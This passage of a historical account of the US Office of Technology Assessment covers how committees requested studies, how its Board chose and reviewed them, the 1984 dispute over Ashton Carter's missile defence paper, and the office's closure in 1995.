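Suspicion of OTA outlasted the dispute. In 1980 the conservative journalist Donald Lambro accused it of bias. In 1984 Warner wrote more favorably that OTA had "satisfied virtually no one in its early years" but had slowly won acceptance under Gibbons. He noted that the early critics had included people on the left, who called OTA a rubber stamp for the White House.

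Warner was mainly concerned about a 1984 OTA paper that criticised President Reagan's missile defence plans. He thought the paper had revived the old doubts. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, who had taken Schweiker's seat on the Board in 1977, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review OTA's operations. Warner also pointed out that *Freeze!*, a book on nuclear arms by Kennedy and Senator Mark Hatfield, drew much of its technical information from an OTA report on the effects of nuclear war. This is poor evidence that Kennedy controlled OTA, because the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had requested the report, Hatfield was a Republican, and anyone could use a published study.

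Representative George Brown, a California Democrat who had been on the Board since the mid-1970s, told Burnham in 1984 that OTA had escaped its early controversy. He now worried instead that it had become too cautious, and he thought it should give Congress clear advice rather than a list of options.

In January 1988 Barton Reppert of the Associated Press reported that conservatives had once seen OTA as "a shadow brain trust" for Kennedy, but that it had largely overcome their suspicions. Ted Stevens of Alaska, the Board's Republican vice chairman, told Reppert that OTA did a good job when it kept to its assigned field. But he also said that it had wasted time trying to be a focal point for dissidents, and that some of its studies had strayed from technology into social policy.

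Stevens was on the Board during the 1977 dispute, but his 1988 complaint was about the subjects OTA chose, not about Kennedy. When the Senate voted to close the office in 1995, he expressed his disappointment on the Senate floor.

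## How a committee's request became a study

The 1972 Act allowed three ways to start an assessment. The chair of any committee of Congress could request one, either on their own initiative or on behalf of the ranking minority member or a majority of the committee. The Board could also start one, as could the Director after consulting the Board. In all three cases, the Board decided whether to pay for the study.

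Other members of Congress had no right to request a study. In the 1972 House debate, which Kunkle quotes, Mosher explained that members could take individual questions to the Library of Congress, while OTA's studies would usually be much larger and would deal with major decisions already before a committee. The rule also meant that a small office did not have to serve 535 members individually.

Some members proposed studies to OTA anyway. OTA listed 38 proposals received in 1975, five of them under "Other Members of the Congress", separate from those of committees and the Board. Three of the five came from subcommittee chairs, whom the Act did not mention. Subcommittee chairs more often got the chair of the full committee to make the request for them.

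### From conversation to proposal

A 1975 study of natural gas shortages began with a letter to OTA on 15 July from Jack Brooks, chairman of the House Government Operations Committee. Brooks, whose amendment had put members of Congress in charge of the Board, was writing for William Moorhead and Gilbert Gude, the Democratic chairman and senior Republican of the committee's energy subcommittee. They wanted to know what would happen if gas ran short that winter, as forecasters expected, and what would follow if the government stopped controlling the price of gas sold across state lines.

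OTA reported on the shortages before the end of the year. It updated the report in early 1977, when severe cold had caused new shortages and Congress was considering the administration's proposals for dealing with them, according to OTA's annual report of March 1977.

Formal requests often followed informal talks. Warner found that OTA's staff kept in close touch with committee aides and suggested subjects to them. If a committee liked a suggestion, it "requested" the study. A Senate aide described this to Warner as continual "lobbying". The practice gave the staff more influence over OTA's work than the Act implied, since a Director who wanted to study something could look for a committee chair willing to request it.

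Members also sought support from one another. On 3 December 1975, Senator Hubert Humphrey, a Board member, asked for a study of national food policy. Within a week, the chairs of the House and Senate agriculture committees and the Senate nutrition committee had written to back it. All four were Democrats, so their letters showed wide interest but not bipartisan support.

According to OTA's *The Assessment Process*, staff considered whether the agency had the resources for a requested study, whether it could provide useful information and whether interest was "broad and bipartisan". Most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and ranking minority member, and many had the support of more than one committee. By 1984 a screening committee of OTA staff also looked at how Congress would use the study, who had a stake in the subject and who might advise on it. The Director then sent a proposal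 to the Board.

### What the Board asked

The Board had developed its selection criteria in consultation with the Advisory Council. The Office of Technology Assessment's report of March 1977 listed eleven questions:

- Is this a major national issue, or likely to become one?
- Can OTA make a unique contribution, or could the committee or another congressional agency do the work?
- How large are the costs and benefits of the policy options, and who would bear or receive them?
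- Is the technology's impact irreversible?
- How soon will the impact come?
- Is enough known to assess the technology and its consequences?
- Is the study of a manageable size?
- What will it cost?
- How long will it take?
- How likely is Congress to act on it?
- Would it complement OTA's other projects or detract from them?

A year earlier, the second question had mentioned only the requesting committee. The new version also mentioned Congress's other agencies, a change consistent with Harold Brown's complaint in December 1975 that OTA was accepting work those agencies could do.

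The Board did not assign weights to these questions, and some of them favoured different kinds of study. Concern about irreversible effects favoured long-range studies, while asking whether Congress was likely to act favoured subjects on which members were already drafting bills.

The Board's rules required a quorum of six voting members, including at least one from each party and one from each chamber. Absent members could vote by proxy but did not count towards the quorum. In his December 1976 report as outgoing chairman, Olin Teague wrote that the Board rarely had a quorum. Attendance fell from 56 per cent in 1974 to 45 per cent in 1976. Many of those counted as present came for only a few minutes or stayed only for the item that concerned them, so a proposal might get its closest attention from the member who wanted it.

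Board members were also among the main requesters of OTA studies. At least ten of the 38 proposals in 1975 came from them or from chairs acting on their behalf. Teague estimated that Board members had made or inspired as many as two-thirds of requests in the first year or so, but that the share had since fallen to a third.

OTA could not do everything that Congress asked. Teague counted requests on 178 subjects by the end of 1976. OTA had completed work on 38, was working on 59 and planned to take up another 28. It had taken no action on the remaining 53, mainly because it lacked money or the Board was undecided. In the same annual report, Daddario gave the total as 173. By 1984, Warner found, OTA was completing 15 to 20 full reports a year at an average cost of $500,000.

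### Panels, reviewers and release

After the Board approved a study, OTA assigned staff to it and set up an advisory panel of experts and people with an interest in the subject. A panel typically had 12 to 20 members and met two or three times. It suggested approaches and criticised drafts, but OTA did not ask it to agree on conclusions. OTA wanted a range of views and took full responsibility for the report's contents.

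As many as 75 to 100 outside reviewers might read a draft, and the project team decided which of their criticisms to accept. The final draft went to the Director with a memo setting out the main criticisms and OTA's replies. If the Director approved the draft, both documents went to the Board.

The Board could refuse to start a study or to authorise the release of a finished one, but the process gave its members no role in editing the text. They could question the Director or delay a report, while the staff wrote the analysis and answered the reviewers. This division of labour was a matter of practice, because the Act made the Board part of OTA and did not expressly forbid it to change a report.

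The Board's early reviews may have been cursory. In 1976 Teague proposed that the Board should not have to consider a final report unless members had received it at least three working days earlier, which suggests that they sometimes had less time. By 1984 the review normally took about two weeks.

The committee that requested the study saw the results first. In the 1970s OTA also agreed with that committee on when to publish, so its chair had some influence over the timing. OTA later sent summaries to every member of Congress.

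### Money for longer-term studies

Committees tended to set early deadlines for the studies they requested, and Congress gave OTA conflicting advice about how far ahead to look. In 1976 a House commission examining OTA's organisation favoured studies that looked further into the future. But the negotiators who settled OTA's budget for the following year praised its energy, oceans and transportation programmes and warned that some other studies might be "nonproductive". Teague thought the negotiators had undervalued programmes whose work took longer, and feared that OTA would be caught between the two views.

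The reserve fund of July 1977, about a quarter of the money for assessments, was meant to protect the longer-term work. In the Office of Technology Assessment's report for that year, Daniel De Simone called it "an explicit commitment" to looking beyond immediate problems.

The fund kept urgent requests from using up the whole budget, but the Board still decided which long-term studies to approve. The fund was also a share of a budget that was smaller than OTA had requested.

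Russell Peterson's list of priorities was a more ambitious attempt to find subjects that committees had overlooked. OTA collected 1,530 suggestions from outside the agency and 2,875 from published work, then reduced them to 30. According to OTA, the Advisory Council spent most of its time on the list for nine months. However, this process could not give the subjects a sponsor in Congress.

### The missile defence paper

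The rules applied in full only to formal assessments. The Board and the Director took the Act's term "assessment activities" to mean full-scale reports, so any member of Congress could ask for a briefing, a workshop or a shorter background paper. Background papers did not need the Board's approval, and the Director could also spend up to $30,000 exploring a subject without it.

In 1984 one such paper caused a serious dispute. President Reagan had proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, and interest in Congress grew during the spring of 1983. OTA expected a request, so it hired Ashton Carter, a former employee and future Secretary of Defense, to study whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could provide such a defence. That November, when the study was about half finished, Senators Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, and Larry Pressler, a Republican, asked OTA to publish it before hearings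 planned for April.

The paper cost $29,700, just under the Director's limit. OTA sent it to Board members on 23 April 1984, Pressler released it on 24 April, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held its hearing on 25 April. Carter had concluded that the prospect of a successful defence of this kind was "so remote" that neither the public nor policymakers should count on it. John Gibbons, the Director, read long passages from the paper to the committee and appeared to agree with Carter.

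Warner argued that people had mistaken one consultant's work for OTA's official judgement. He also objected that Carter had links to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the missile defence programme, and that the paper might have disclosed secrets. The Defense Department said the paper contained errors and asked OTA to withdraw it.

In response, Gibbons asked three outsiders to review the paper and the department's criticisms. They were Charles Townes, a physicist at Berkeley; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former defence official. All three praised the paper and advised against withdrawing it. Warner dismissed them as unsympathetic to missile defence, although he gave evidence of this only for Townes. Kunkle reports that the accusations about secrets did not hold up.

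OTA's head of congressional affairs promised Warner that the agency would take extra care to treat controversial subjects fairly, and OTA began working with the Pentagon on a standard procedure for clearing sensitive material. The Advisory Council was less forgiving than the three reviewers. It told Gibbons that it was dissatisfied with the paper and that OTA should not publish anything similarly flawed.

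Warner's complaint about procedure was sound, whatever the paper's technical merits. OTA's *The Implications of Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Medical Technology* (1980) described background papers as usually "not of immediate policy interest", and a notice in the front stated that the Board had neither reviewed nor approved the document. A paper timed for a Senate hearing on one of the President's main defence plans hardly fitted that description. Board members also had the paper for only one day before its release, when the custom was at least three.

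A Board vote might not have satisfied the critics. On 22 March, a month before the paper came out, the Board had ordered a full assessment of missile defence. Warner objected to that study too, because he counted about four opponents of the programme on its advisory panel for every sympathiser. Senator Ted Stevens warned at the March meeting that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking on such partisan subjects.

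### Who had a stake in OTA

OTA survived that dispute, but Republican leaders announced plans to abolish it soon after winning both chambers in November 1994. They argued mainly that Congress should save money and that other agencies could take over the work. The Senate Republican Policy Committee suggested the Congressional Research Service. Robert Walker of Pennsylvania, the incoming chairman of the House Science Committee, said that if OTA stayed, its studies would have to be shorter-term and more useful to the members who wrote spending bills. OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

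The charge of duplication predated the new majority. In 1970 Lester Jayson, who ran what became the Congressional Research Service, told Congress that placing technology assessment in his agency would save money on buildings, administration and senior staff. But he warned that the agency had no experience of defending controversial findings in public. Once OTA was running, it exchanged lists of current projects with the other congressional agencies every two weeks to avoid duplicating work.

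Kunkle, writing before OTA closed, saw a dilemma. The office had won acceptance by answering committees' questions and avoiding controversy, which made it look more like the Congressional Research Service. Claiming a more independent role now would alarm the new majority, but promising only quick answers would leave little reason to keep OTA as a separate agency.

The complaint about lateness was partly justified, because a full assessment took one to two years and a Congress lasts only two. A chair who requested a study might have lost the post or finished with the bill by the time the study arrived. Shorter studies would have reduced the delay, but they would also have lost much of what distinguished OTA's work.

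OTA's supporters partly blamed the request rules for its weak defence. Since only chairs could ask for a full study, most members had never had one done for them and had little reason to fight for the office. The effect was probably greatest among House Republicans, who had been in the minority since 1955. None of the House chairs who took over in January 1995 had been able to request a study as a chair before, although some had joined requests as ranking minority members.

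OTA's Republican defenders fit this explanation. Amo Houghton, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens had all served on the Board and knew the office well. The Congressional Research Service, which answered questions from any member, survived, but it was also much larger and older, so its survival does not prove that wider access would have saved OTA.

### Proposals to change the rules

Letting every member request a full study would have given more of Congress a stake in OTA, but also added to the backlog. By the end of 1976, OTA had taken no action on 30 per cent of the subjects it had received, even though only committee chairs, the Board and the Director could request studies. Extending that right would have required a larger budget or a strict way of choosing among requests.

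Most proposals made while OTA was open concerned how the Board supervised it. In 1976 Teague suggested an executive committee of one member from each party in each chamber, plus the Director. It would handle routine business and review studies in progress, and the full Board would meet less often. This would have kept the balance between the parties while asking less of members who seldom attended.

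To tighten control, Warner proposed that the Board, or an executive committee of its members, approve every publication and that Congress cut the Director's spending limit to $20,000. He also proposed letting advisory panels veto all or part of a report they thought biased or inaccurate. This veto would have moved power away from elected members, and it could have let panel members with an interest in the outcome block findings that hurt them.

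Later proposals differed over whether to keep the 1972 Board. The 2019 bill to revive OTA would have kept it but changed how Congress appointed its members. A National Academy of Public Administration study, which Congress had ordered in 2018, instead recommended strengthening the science work of the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office). It also proposed a new office for a congressional science and technology adviser, with a coordinating council. According to the Congressional Research Service, the academy did not evaluate bringing back OTA, because Congress had been building up technology assessment elsewhere since 2002.
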